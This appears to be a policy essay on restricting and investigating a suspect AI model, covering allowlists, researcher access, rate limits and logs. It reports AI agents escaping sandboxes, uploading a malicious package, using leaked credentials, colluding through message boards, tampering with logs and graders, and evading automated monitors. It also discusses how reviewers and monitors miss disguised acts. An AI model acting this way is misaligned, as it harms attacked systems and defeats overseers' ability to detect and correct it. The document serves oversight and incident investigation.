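These numbers come from services that almost anyone can sign up for, so they overstate the risk to a short allowlist. Nobody could add 24,000 fake accounts to a list of 100 organisations. But fraudsters also exploit special programmes. Anthropic found that they most commonly exploited accounts for education, security research and start-ups, and it has strengthened verification for all three. Restricting a model would also make each genuine member's access more valuable, which gives outsiders a reason to bribe or hack a member.

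Resale would be especially damaging with a suspect model. The developer can see the reseller but not its customers, so it can't warn them about the suspected fault or ask them what the model did. Their reports could also be misleading, because the reseller may have given them a different model. Qian cites an audit of 17 resale services in which a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for the real one.

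A developer will rarely catch resale by looking at one account. Anthropic's totals average roughly 670 exchanges per false account, which might pass for a busy customer's use. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts and noticing shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing. If the access list is short, staff could compare accounts by hand and ask a member why its use had doubled or why its requests were unrelated to its stated purpose.

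### Claude Mythos Preview and the contractor

Restricted models have attracted intruders too. Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, but in April 2026 Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a small group had been using the model continuously since its release. One member reportedly worked for a contractor. The group combined that person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was located. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

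Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor, so the well-publicised case is unconfirmed. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

If the report is accurate, the group came in through a supplier, so Anthropic's choice of partners made no difference. The real access list is everyone with working credentials, including contractors, testers and the developer's own staff. A developer should compile that list from its login systems rather than its contracts, then ask about every unexpected name.

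### When attackers can take over listed accounts

In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer eventually abandons its allowlist. Company C sells access to Model C, which is very capable at scientific research, and uses filters to block dangerous requests. Another company's powerful model then leaks onto the internet, and people use it to write requests that get past Company C's filters. Model C begins to give out dangerous information, including a method for making a deadly disease spread through the air.

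Company C cannot repair the filters quickly enough. It considers keeping access for its preapproved customers and the specialists who test its safeguards, but concludes that attackers could use the leaked model to hack those accounts and continue their attacks through them. It withdraws Model C from everyone and helps safety-critical customers switch first, to weaker systems or human operators. It then trains its defences against a copy of the leaked model, tests them and restores service.

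Whether to keep an access list depends on how much harm one stolen account can do and how well the accounts are secured. In this case, a single successful request could release the recipe for a weapon, so even a short list was too risky. If the worst outcome were a large bill, as at METR, the developer could keep the list and replace the keys. If every listed customer had used physical security keys and approved addresses, Company C might reasonably have kept a few customers on the list, though probably not while it was still unsure how capable the attackers were.

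### When the model can use credentials itself

When a vetted user runs a suspect model, the model is already inside a listed account and does not have to hack into one. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic have obtained credentials that nobody meant them to have. If a suspect agent found another customer's key to the same model, it could in principle start more copies of itself under that customer's name.

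If the model makes requests without the customer's knowledge, identity checks would lead investigators to the wrong culprit. Qian observes that KYC assumes a provider can trace behaviour to an identifiable person, but here that person would be an honest customer. Contracts can make this worse. OpenAI holds customers responsible for everything done with their approved credentials, and requires them to cover other people's losses from uses that break the programme's terms. This encourages customers to protect their keys, but it also gives them a reason to keep quiet about the model's misconduct, since they might have to pay for it. A contract for a suspect model should exempt customers from liability for harm that the model caused against their instructions.

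Customers should keep their keys to the model where the model can't read them, and the keys should expire quickly. A person with a physical security key should approve each new session, since software can't physically touch the key. After any incident, the customer should replace every credential the agent could reach, as METR did with its server. The developer should not let the suspect model or a sibling model review applications, manage the access list or operate the system that revokes access.

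Unlike Company C, the developer runs the suspect model on its own servers, so it can stop every copy at once, whichever account started it. That makes it reasonable to keep the list while the danger is only theoretical. But if logs show the model using a credential that nobody gave it, the list no longer controls who or what is using the model. The developer should then withdraw the agent from everyone, though it may still offer a version that can only answer in text.

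### Signs that a list is failing

Outsiders such as journalists, regulators and other customers can't inspect a developer's login records. They can still look for several signs:

- Resellers advertise the restricted model. An advert is weak evidence because the seller may be substituting something cheaper. It becomes much stronger if someone with legitimate access tests the product and finds that it behaves like the real model.
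- Outsiders discover the breaches. A news report revealed the alleged access to Mythos Preview, and a stranger found METR's website bug. One such case may be bad luck, but if the developer never finds a problem first, its monitoring is probably poor.
- The developer can count its approved organisations but not the people, contractors and active keys behind them. A count of Anthropic's partners would not have included the contractor in the Mythos case.
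- Nobody ever leaves the list. Over several months some employees will change jobs and some companies will change owners, so a long list with no removals suggests that the developer has stopped rechecking it.

Complaints from rejected applicants are harder to interpret. They may show that the checks are strict or merely unreliable, because the same checks can reject a genuine security researcher and accept an impostor who uses someone else's face in the selfie test.

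## Giving researchers access to the suspect model

Safety researchers are the only people on the access list who want the model because it is suspect. A developer may have good reason to let them run it even after withdrawing it from every customer. Research-only access doesn't help keep hospitals or power companies running, so the developer has to justify it entirely by what the research could reveal.

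### Questions that need a running model

Records can show what a model did, but they are a poor guide to whether it would do the same again, how far it would go in other circumstances, how training produced the behaviour, and whether a fix works. Researchers usually have to run the model to find out. To study the effects of training, they also need its earlier versions and training data.

Experimenting on a suspect model can substantially change the conclusion about its behavior, as Anthropic found with its own models. The company disclosed three break-ins by its models during hacking tests and later found a fourth. The models' instructions had said they had no internet access. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. After experimenting on the models, it concluded that they had been reckless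 and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing with the task.

In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's researchers replayed the record to just before the model committed itself to the upload, added signs that the internet was real, and let it continue. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs with or without the signs. The model's stated belief therefore explained little of its behaviour, and nobody could have established this finding from the original record alone.

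A good outcome can also be luck. One of Anthropic's internal research models stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. When researchers reran it from points in the same record, it continued the attack in most runs.

Anthropic simulated the incidents to see how far the models would go. In one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, versus about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had cut off all access to Mythos 5 and studied one of the newer models instead, it would have badly underestimated the problem.

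As a simple remedy, the researchers also reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. A developer that tested only the first arrangement might wrongly conclude that the reminder fixed the problem.

Anthropic made less progress in explaining how training had produced the behaviour. It examined its training data and its production models back to the Claude 4 series, but found no single root cause. It did find that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the biased reasoning on a new test.

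These methods also have weaknesses. Mythos 5's answers depended on how researchers phrased their questions. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its answers were private notes, and in 13% otherwise. In the simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do on real systems.

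### Six levels of access

Ordinary customer access is too limited for much of this work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), citing Bucknall and Trager (2023) and others, reports that existing APIs lacked the depth and flexibility that many kinds of research and evaluation need. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) lists what outside researchers should be able to study, including a model's internal workings, its earlier versions and the "base model" (the model before its developer trains it to behave as an assistant). Companies often make older models unavailable, even though researchers still benefit from studying them.

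*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access, and later work has adopted its terms. With black-box access, a researcher can only send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access gives full access to the system, including the weights. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as its code, training data and internal test results.

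In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to study it. They combine these into three levels, which they hope will clarify the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, since the code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define it. They suggest that the deepest level might suit cases where a deployment decision depends on the results, as it does for almost any suspect model.

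They address what a model can do. To study what it is inclined to do, it helps to divide access more finely and to consider whether each level gives the model a chance to act.

| Access | What it can establish | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Records of past behaviour | What the model did, and in what order | Leaks of private data or working attack methods |
| Live queries | Whether the behaviour recurs, and under what conditions | The model can act again; a thief could use a stolen key |
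| Written reasoning | What reasons the model gives for its actions | Rivals could learn from it if it leaks |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Whether a dangerous ability lies dormant; whether retraining removes the fault | New versions of the model, some perhaps more dangerous |
| Internal workings | Whether the model's internal state fits what it writes | Exposure of its design or, with full access, theft of the weights |
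| Training data and methods | When the behaviour arose and whether training rewarded it | Exposure of valuable trade secrets |

Researchers who read old records or search training data might leak secrets, but they don't give the model any opportunity to act, so a developer that is nervous about running the model can start by allowing only this kind of access. Live queries can also be fairly safe if the model has nothing real to act on. In some of Anthropic's experiments, another Claude model made up the replies to the suspect model's commands.

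*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least live queries, because they let the auditor test the system on new cases. Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough. Researchers can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs, and they can't study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without correcting the underlying flaw, so researchers checking a fix should keep some of their tests secret from the developer.

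A model's written reasoning helps researchers tell whether it is refusing, underperforming or unable to do a task. But the reasoning doesn't always include everything that influences the model, so researchers can also study its activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes an input. Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in ordinary language and found weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state. The tool can produce false descriptions, so Anthropic gave more weight to findings that a second method supported. It still trusted the written reasoning and the model's answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

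Researchers can do most of this work without a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which researchers run whatever analysis they like on the developer's system but can't copy the model. But even partial access can reveal secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out its size and parts of its design.

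How long researchers have access to the model matters as much as how deep that access is. Apollo Research and the British government's AI institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, who classify more than 20 working days as a long evaluation. Researchers who have only a few days must rely on existing tests, but investigating a suspect model often requires new tests designed around the incident.

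### What METR proposed and what it received

METR published a proposal for investigating misaligned behaviour on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. METR wanted companies to log incidents of misaligned behaviour systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the most serious ones. METR had already documented 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

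The next day, METR agreed to investigate the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research. Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data.

The investigators had seven agreed questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, which is reasonable because so many of the test's tasks were impossible. But its answer could also shift attention from the model to the test more easily than the answers to the other six.

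OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. At first it provided about 285, found by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third visit it added a larger set, found by searching for any agent that had used the main message board. This set gave a much fairer picture of the agents that had not joined the attack. The investigators also talked in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers.

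METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in free credits for running Sol, which did most of the reading. OpenAI also raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and let them use Sol without the cyber filters that had been blocking their work.

But they could not query IM1, the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it because the company had quarantined the model.

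| | METR's proposal | Terms of the OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Sol, but not IM1 |
| Records | Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts and the main message board; more data on request |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Training | Search the training data; ideally, retrain without parts of it | Outside the scope |
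| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |

Six of the seven questions closely matched ones in METR's proposal. The agreement left out three others: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in different circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and could correct it. Answering these largely requires a running model or its training data, so METR could give a detailed account of the attack but not of what IM1 might do next.

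Anthropic later gave METR terms that are closer to the proposal. METR is to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents over an initial eight weeks, which the two organisations can agree to extend. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

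### Whether the OpenAI terms were too narrow

Critics objected that three people were too few, that the investigators could not experiment on IM1, and that the period OpenAI set, from 26 June to 13 July, was too short. That period excluded the first unauthorised message boards, in May, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Some critics said that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite METR again.

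The findings still have value, although the criticism of the investigation's scope is fair. OpenAI let METR describe the general scope and terms freely, so readers can see what the investigators were unable to examine. The company also supplied more data when the investigators showed that the first set was inadequate. Without the investigation, the public would have had only OpenAI's version of how its agents had reasoned and collaborated.

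There was also a serious case for denying researchers access to IM1. They would have studied it in a sealed test environment, and its agents had just broken out of one. OpenAI was still building stronger isolation in late August, so in July it could hardly have promised that a new experiment would stay contained. Each outside login would also have been another credential that could be stolen, as METR's key was.

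OpenAI learned a good deal without running the model. It found in its training records that cheating had been rewarded, and that severe forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to IM1.

OpenAI could say only that rewards for probing its systems "may have contributed" to IM1's behaviour. Researchers could test this by training a version without those rewards and comparing it with IM1. Nobody can check whether the new alignment training would have changed IM1, or whether the agents that refused to join the attack would refuse again. Anthropic's experience with its internal research model suggests that some might not.

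I think OpenAI was right to lock IM1 away in July. The case for keeping it locked away weakens as the company builds better isolation, and quarantine is reversible. OpenAI could start by letting researchers replay short parts of the record with simulated replies, which would give the model no network to attack.

### Who chooses the researchers

OpenAI chose its own investigators, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, but at least one of them had been publicly critical. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Greenblatt had posted a 13-point list of matters OpenAI should explain, including whether its models had colluded. A company can also choose sympathetic investigators, so readers have to judge each choice separately.

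METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment from the companies it evaluates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But it does accept model access and free tokens, and it needs the companies' cooperation. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR wrote that it knew harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

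OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms. The private version of METR's report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. METR paraphrased some of the others and stated that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

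Redaction did more damage to a different METR report. In November 2026, METR published a study of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so the public had to trust METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the study harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster.

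That defence is plausible for a report on the speed of research but weaker for one on a suspect model, because customers and the owners of attacked systems need to know what the model might do to them. One compromise is to let researchers see everything and comment publicly on each type of redaction. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria.

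Under a better arrangement, the developer would not have sole control over which researchers get access. A government institute or an independent panel could keep a list of qualified teams, and the developer could reject a team only for a stated security or conflict-of-interest reason. Few people have the skills, so the same organisations might still do most of the work, but their future access would no longer depend on one company's goodwill.

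### Legal protection for good-faith study

The usual contracts mainly protect the developer. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters and agreed rules for the evaluation among the legal safeguards against leaks. Researchers need protection too, because studying a suspect model may require things that a customer's contract forbids, such as provoking it into an attack.

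The developer would agree not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for tests within the agreed rules, even if the results are embarrassing. Security researchers call this promise a safe harbour. A researcher should lose the protection for deliberately stealing data or using the model for private gain, but not for an honest mistake that they report promptly.

A developer's promise not to take legal action against researchers binds only the developer. If the model escapes during a test and damages a hospital's computers, the hospital may still sue the researchers, and a prosecutor may still investigate them. The developer should therefore agree to cover the cost of other people's claims when the researchers followed the rules. It should also let them warn a victim or the authorities about an urgent danger without asking permission.

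### The dismissals at OpenAI

The developer's own staff also need protection, because outside researchers depend on them to explain the data. News emerged in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

In an account quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't tell him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Korbak believes he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

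Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang warned that employees would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside groups.

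OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said it had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. The company said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

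thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. That is weak evidence, since few outsiders can know what the three shared. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it can't publish, or it may have used a vague policy to remove critics.

Either way, the dismissals could make the next investigation harder. METR relied on OpenAI's researchers to speak frankly, and their colleagues have seen METR's main contact lose his job. Clear written permission to share information would help under both accounts, because honest staff would know what they could say and the company could point to a specific rule if someone broke it. Anthropic's agreement with METR, which explicitly lets employees share confidential information, is a good precedent.

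### Model terms for research-only access

A developer could publish terms like these before it has a suspect model, then fill in the names and dates when it needs them.

- The researchers may use the model only to study it. They may not use its output in other work or to train other models, except for test versions that they delete afterwards.
- An independent body chooses the researchers from a list of qualified teams. The developer can object only for a stated security or conflict-of-interest reason.
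- The investigation covers whether the behaviour recurs, how far it goes, how training produced it and whether the proposed fix works. The researchers may add questions, and the developer may not remove any.
- Work starts with complete records and training data. Live queries follow once an outside security team has tested the isolation, then fine-tuning and study of the internal workings if the questions require them.
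- The weights stay on the developer's servers. The model has no route to the internet, no working credentials and no contact with other agents outside the experiment.
- The researchers use an unrelated model to help analyse the results where they can. If they have to use the suspect model or a sibling, they say so and check a random sample by hand.
- The first period lasts eight weeks. The researchers can extend it if the developer supplies important data late or if they find a new form of the fault.
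- Named employees have written permission to answer questions, with a short list of subjects they may not discuss. The developer may not punish them for answers that follow these rules.
- The developer has two weeks to propose redactions, limited to personal data, security weaknesses that still need repair and specified trade secrets. The researchers may describe what it removed and how that affects their conclusions.
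- The developer will not sue the researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith work within these rules, and will cover claims from anyone the model harms during that work.
- If the developer refuses to run the model at all, it explains why in writing to the independent body and names the date on which it will reconsider.

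## Setting rate limits and keeping logs

Everyone on the access list, including the researchers, should use the suspect model under rate limits and logging. Rate limits slow any harm the model does, and logs give the developer a chance to find it. Limits also make logs more useful, because reviewers can read only so many sessions a day.

### What each cap slows

A developer can apply the caps that O'Brien and colleagues list to each user or to a whole organisation, by the hour or by the day. It can also limit session length, the number of agents running at once and how much a customer spends.

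| Cap | Harm it slows | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Persuasion; large amounts of slanted work | One prompt can start a long chain of actions |
| Actions | Damage by an agent; probing for weaknesses | A single action may be enough |
| Session length | Faults that build up during a long task | An agent can leave notes for a later session |
| Simultaneous agents | Agents pooling their work | Agents that run one after another can still pass messages |
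| Users | Spread of harm to more people | A few users may hold most of the privileges |
| Applications | Spread of harm through products built on the model | One application may serve millions |
| Spending | Runaway agents and stolen keys, such as the one METR failed to notice | Some harmful acts cost almost nothing |

Some evidence supports limiting session length. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found that the longer a model could work on a test task, the more likely it was to probe its environment and eventually join the unauthorised message board. Harder tasks also raised the risk. Some agents had reasoning budgets far beyond those in OpenAI's public products.

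Ending a session clears the model's working memory, but that may not be enough. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication often began when an agent left a note for itself in an outside system and other agents came across it. A developer that relies on short sessions should therefore also wipe any storage that the next session could read.

The developer's own servers have to enforce the caps, because a suspect model may ignore an instruction to stop.

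A sensible rate limit is the amount of use each permitted job needs, plus a small margin. If a hospital's approved work takes about 40 sessions a day, a cap of 50 should cause little trouble, and the provider's staff can call the hospital if it reaches the cap. Each organisation should have a total cap as well as one for each user, since otherwise it could get more use by adding accounts. A cap could also cause damage by cutting an agent off halfway through a change to a database, so the customer needs a way to reverse unfinished work.

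Raising a rate limit can have effects that nobody has tested. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, Company A lets users send more prompts per hour. Autonomous agents that used to stall several minutes into each hour can now keep working, and some are soon running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. Company A restores the limit for most customers and takes several months to lift it again.

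### Microsoft's limits on Bing chat

Microsoft limited use of its Bing search engine's chatbot in February 2023, when testers found that it could become rude or appear emotional. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) dates the limits to 17 February. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. Microsoft allowed five turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and Bing's reply as a turn. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with the context cleared.

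Microsoft's data suggested that few people would mind the limits. The vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But in an earlier post about the first week of testing, Microsoft had mentioned a few two-hour sessions with the chatbot.

Microsoft began relaxing the limits within days. A follow-up post quoted by TipRanks attributed the limits to "a handful of cases in which long chat sessions confused the underlying model". Many users had asked for longer chats, so Microsoft first raised the session limit to six turns. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) reported that the daily limit rose to 60 and then, on 24 February, to 100. Microsoft also stopped counting queries from the ordinary search results page. By March the limits were 10 turns per session and 120 per day,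 according to Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10*.

The session limit was well chosen because it addressed the circumstances in which the fault appeared. The daily limit helped less, since a user could still have ten short conversations in a row. Microsoft also acted quickly, before it had a full explanation of the fault.

Microsoft's relaxation of the limits is a less reassuring precedent, because when it first raised them it cited users' requests rather than a repair to the model. That was tolerable for a chatbot whose faults users could easily see in its replies. A suspect agent's faults may be hidden, so a lack of complaints would be much weaker evidence that a higher limit is safe.

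### How much a small team can review

A simple calculation shows how restricting access helps reviewers. Let r be the share of sessions they read, d the chance that they recognise a harmful act in a session they read, and k the number of harmful acts, each in a different session. The chance of catching any one act is rd, so the chance of missing all of them is (1 − rd)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

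1 − (1 − rd)^k

Suppose that reviewers can read 5,000 sessions a day and recognise 60% of the harmful acts they read.

| | 1 million sessions a day | 10,000 sessions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions read (r) | 0.5% | 50% |
| Chance of catching one act (rd) | 0.3% | 30% |
| Chance of catching at least one of ten | About 3% | About 97% |
| Average number of acts by the first catch | 333 | 3.3 |

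The restriction reduces the number of harmful acts the model commits before reviewers discover one, though they don't necessarily discover it sooner. If the model commits one harmful act in every 10,000 sessions, the public version commits 100 a day and the restricted version commits one. Reviewers catch an average of 0.3 a day in both cases, so they take a little over three days on average to find the first one. By then, the public version has committed about 333 harmful acts and the restricted version three or four.

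Software can also scan every session and flag the ones people should read. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. With a million sessions a day, it would flag about 10,000, twice as many as the reviewers can read, and their chance of catching any one harmful act would rise from 0.3% to about 27%. With 10,000 sessions a day, it would flag about 100, the reviewers could read them all, and the chance would be 54%. In this example, good software alone helps nearly as much as restriction alone, so limited review capacity is a stronger reason to restrict access when the developer doesn't have such software.

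These results hold only if the harmful acts are independent and randomly distributed among sessions, which they aren't if the model chooses when to misbehave. If it misbehaves only in very long sessions that reviewers tend to skip, the relevant r is close to zero, even if reviewers read half of all sessions.

The acts may also resemble one another. Suppose reviewers recognise 60% of the disguises a model might use and never recognise the rest. If the model uses the same disguise ten times, the chance of catching it at 10,000 sessions a day is about 60% instead of 97%, because reviewers who can't recognise the disguise will miss it every time.

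The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that the agents evaded automated security checks but put less effort into avoiding humans, which is mildly encouraging. But the agents were trying to satisfy an automated grader, so a model with a different aim might try harder to deceive people.

The result is also not reassuring if the model needs only one act to cause harm. With k = 1, the reviewers have a 30% chance of catching the act even under restriction, and they may not read the session until after the harm is done.

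### What a log should hold

A useful log lets an investigator reconstruct what happened without having to trust the model's account of it. For each session it should record:

- the user, the organisation and the key, so that the developer knows whom to call;
- the full input, including standing instructions and any documents or messages the agent read, so that investigators can tell whether an instruction came from the user;
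- the full output, including any written reasoning;
- every action, with its time and result;
- the permissions the agent had at that moment, which indicate how much damage it could have done;
- the exact version of the model, its harness and its safeguards, so that investigators can tell whether a fault is limited to one version;
- any warnings from monitoring software, and who approved the agent's requests.

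OpenAI already keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, and these may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated checks. But a developer sees only part of what an agent does on a customer's computer. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, some tools run in the customer's own environment, and screenshots and files stay there too. The developer can log the model's commands and the replies from the customer's software, but the customer has to record what actually changed on the machine.

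Thirty days is too short a time to keep a suspect model's logs. The first known message on the agents' message board dates from 12 May, but OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, 69 days later. If OpenAI had deleted its research records after 30 days, it would have lost the records of both that message and the agents' first unauthorised access to the internet, on 26 May. A developer should stop deleting a model's logs as soon as it suspects the model, and keep them until the investigation is over and any fix has been in use for several months. Anthropic already keeps some records for longer than 30 days. It may keep a flagged session for up to two years, and it keeps its activity feed, a separate record for customers' compliance teams, for six years.

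Stored logs can also be stolen or misused, so few people should be able to read them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a reasonable arrangement for its most capable models. Automated systems check the stored conversations, and staff can't read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when the automated systems flag it. Each time they do, the access is logged in a tamper-proof record that they can't suppress.

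These rules protect customers from the developer's staff, but a suspect model's logs also need protection from the model. OpenAI found that models involved in the Hugging Face incident had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to make results they got by cheating look genuine. For example, they planted malicious code in the program that evaluated them and printed text designed to mislead it. OpenAI also observed attempts to manipulate records of the models' tool use, but none of these changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw.

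The developer's servers should therefore write the log, and the agent should have no access to it. Nobody should be able to change an entry once it is written. A second copy under separate credentials would help if an agent obtained the keys to the monitoring system, as OpenAI's agents did. The developer should also test the software that reads the logs against text meant to fool it, because that software processes everything the model writes.

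### Why reviewers need the whole sequence

A harmful plan can look innocent to a reviewer who reads one step at a time. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent planned to run unauthorised code on the company's systems but paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. A reviewer who saw only the last step would see an agent following an instruction, and would need the earlier steps to learn that the instruction came from another agent rather than a person.

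The steps may also be in different sessions. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Aleah Houze gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. Either question could be routine, but together they may point to an attack. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds a case of misalignment, in which an agent keeps acting after the user has told it to stop. Its later actions may look ordinary to anyone who has not seen the order to stop.

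Reviewers also need to compare logs across users. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent found exposed passwords and shared them, and another later used them to break in. If two customers' agents had divided the work like this, neither customer's log would have shown the whole attack.

Short sessions can make this problem worse. If a cap splits one long job into 20 sessions, they all need a common label in the log so that reviewers can reconstruct the job.

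Written reasoning makes a long sequence of actions easier to follow, but it does not always reflect a model's real motives (Fortune, 2026). When the reasoning and the actions disagree, reviewers should give more weight to the actions.

### Customers who were promised that nothing would be kept

Some businesses have zero data retention contracts, which require the developer to delete their prompts and the model's answers as soon as it has processed each request. This protects trade secrets, patients' records and lawyers' confidential papers, but leaves the developer with no record of those exchanges to read after an incident. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* warns that detailed logging can conflict with privacy protections, and advises organisations to settle the conflict before an incident.

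From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required customers of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. Its reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and wrote in a risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success". CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of them.

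In September, Anthropic announced an alternative that it had designed with more than 100 customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a customer can store the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software looks for patterns across sessions and accounts and sends any warning to the customer's staff, who decide what to do. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, retaining logs for 30 days was still the default in November, with a temporary exception for eligible customers using Fable models until the new system is ready.

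OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, also checks related exchanges automatically and lets the customer control either the storage or the encryption keys. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert, but its staff don't see the content unless the customer shares it.

Both systems are a good compromise when the concern is misuse, but they have two weaknesses when the model itself is suspect. First, most of the evidence stays with the customer. A bank may dismiss one odd action as a glitch, whereas a developer that saw the same action at six banks would recognise a fault in its model. Second, an agent that works in the customer's cloud with the customer's privileges may be able to reach logs stored there. The logs would need to be kept in a separate account that the agent can't access.

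It is usually best to make full logging a condition of access and keep the most sensitive material away from the model. Anthropic already lets a customer turn on retention for one workspace and keep zero retention in the others. A law firm could use the suspect model in the workspace with retention to check its own software, and keep its clients' documents elsewhere.

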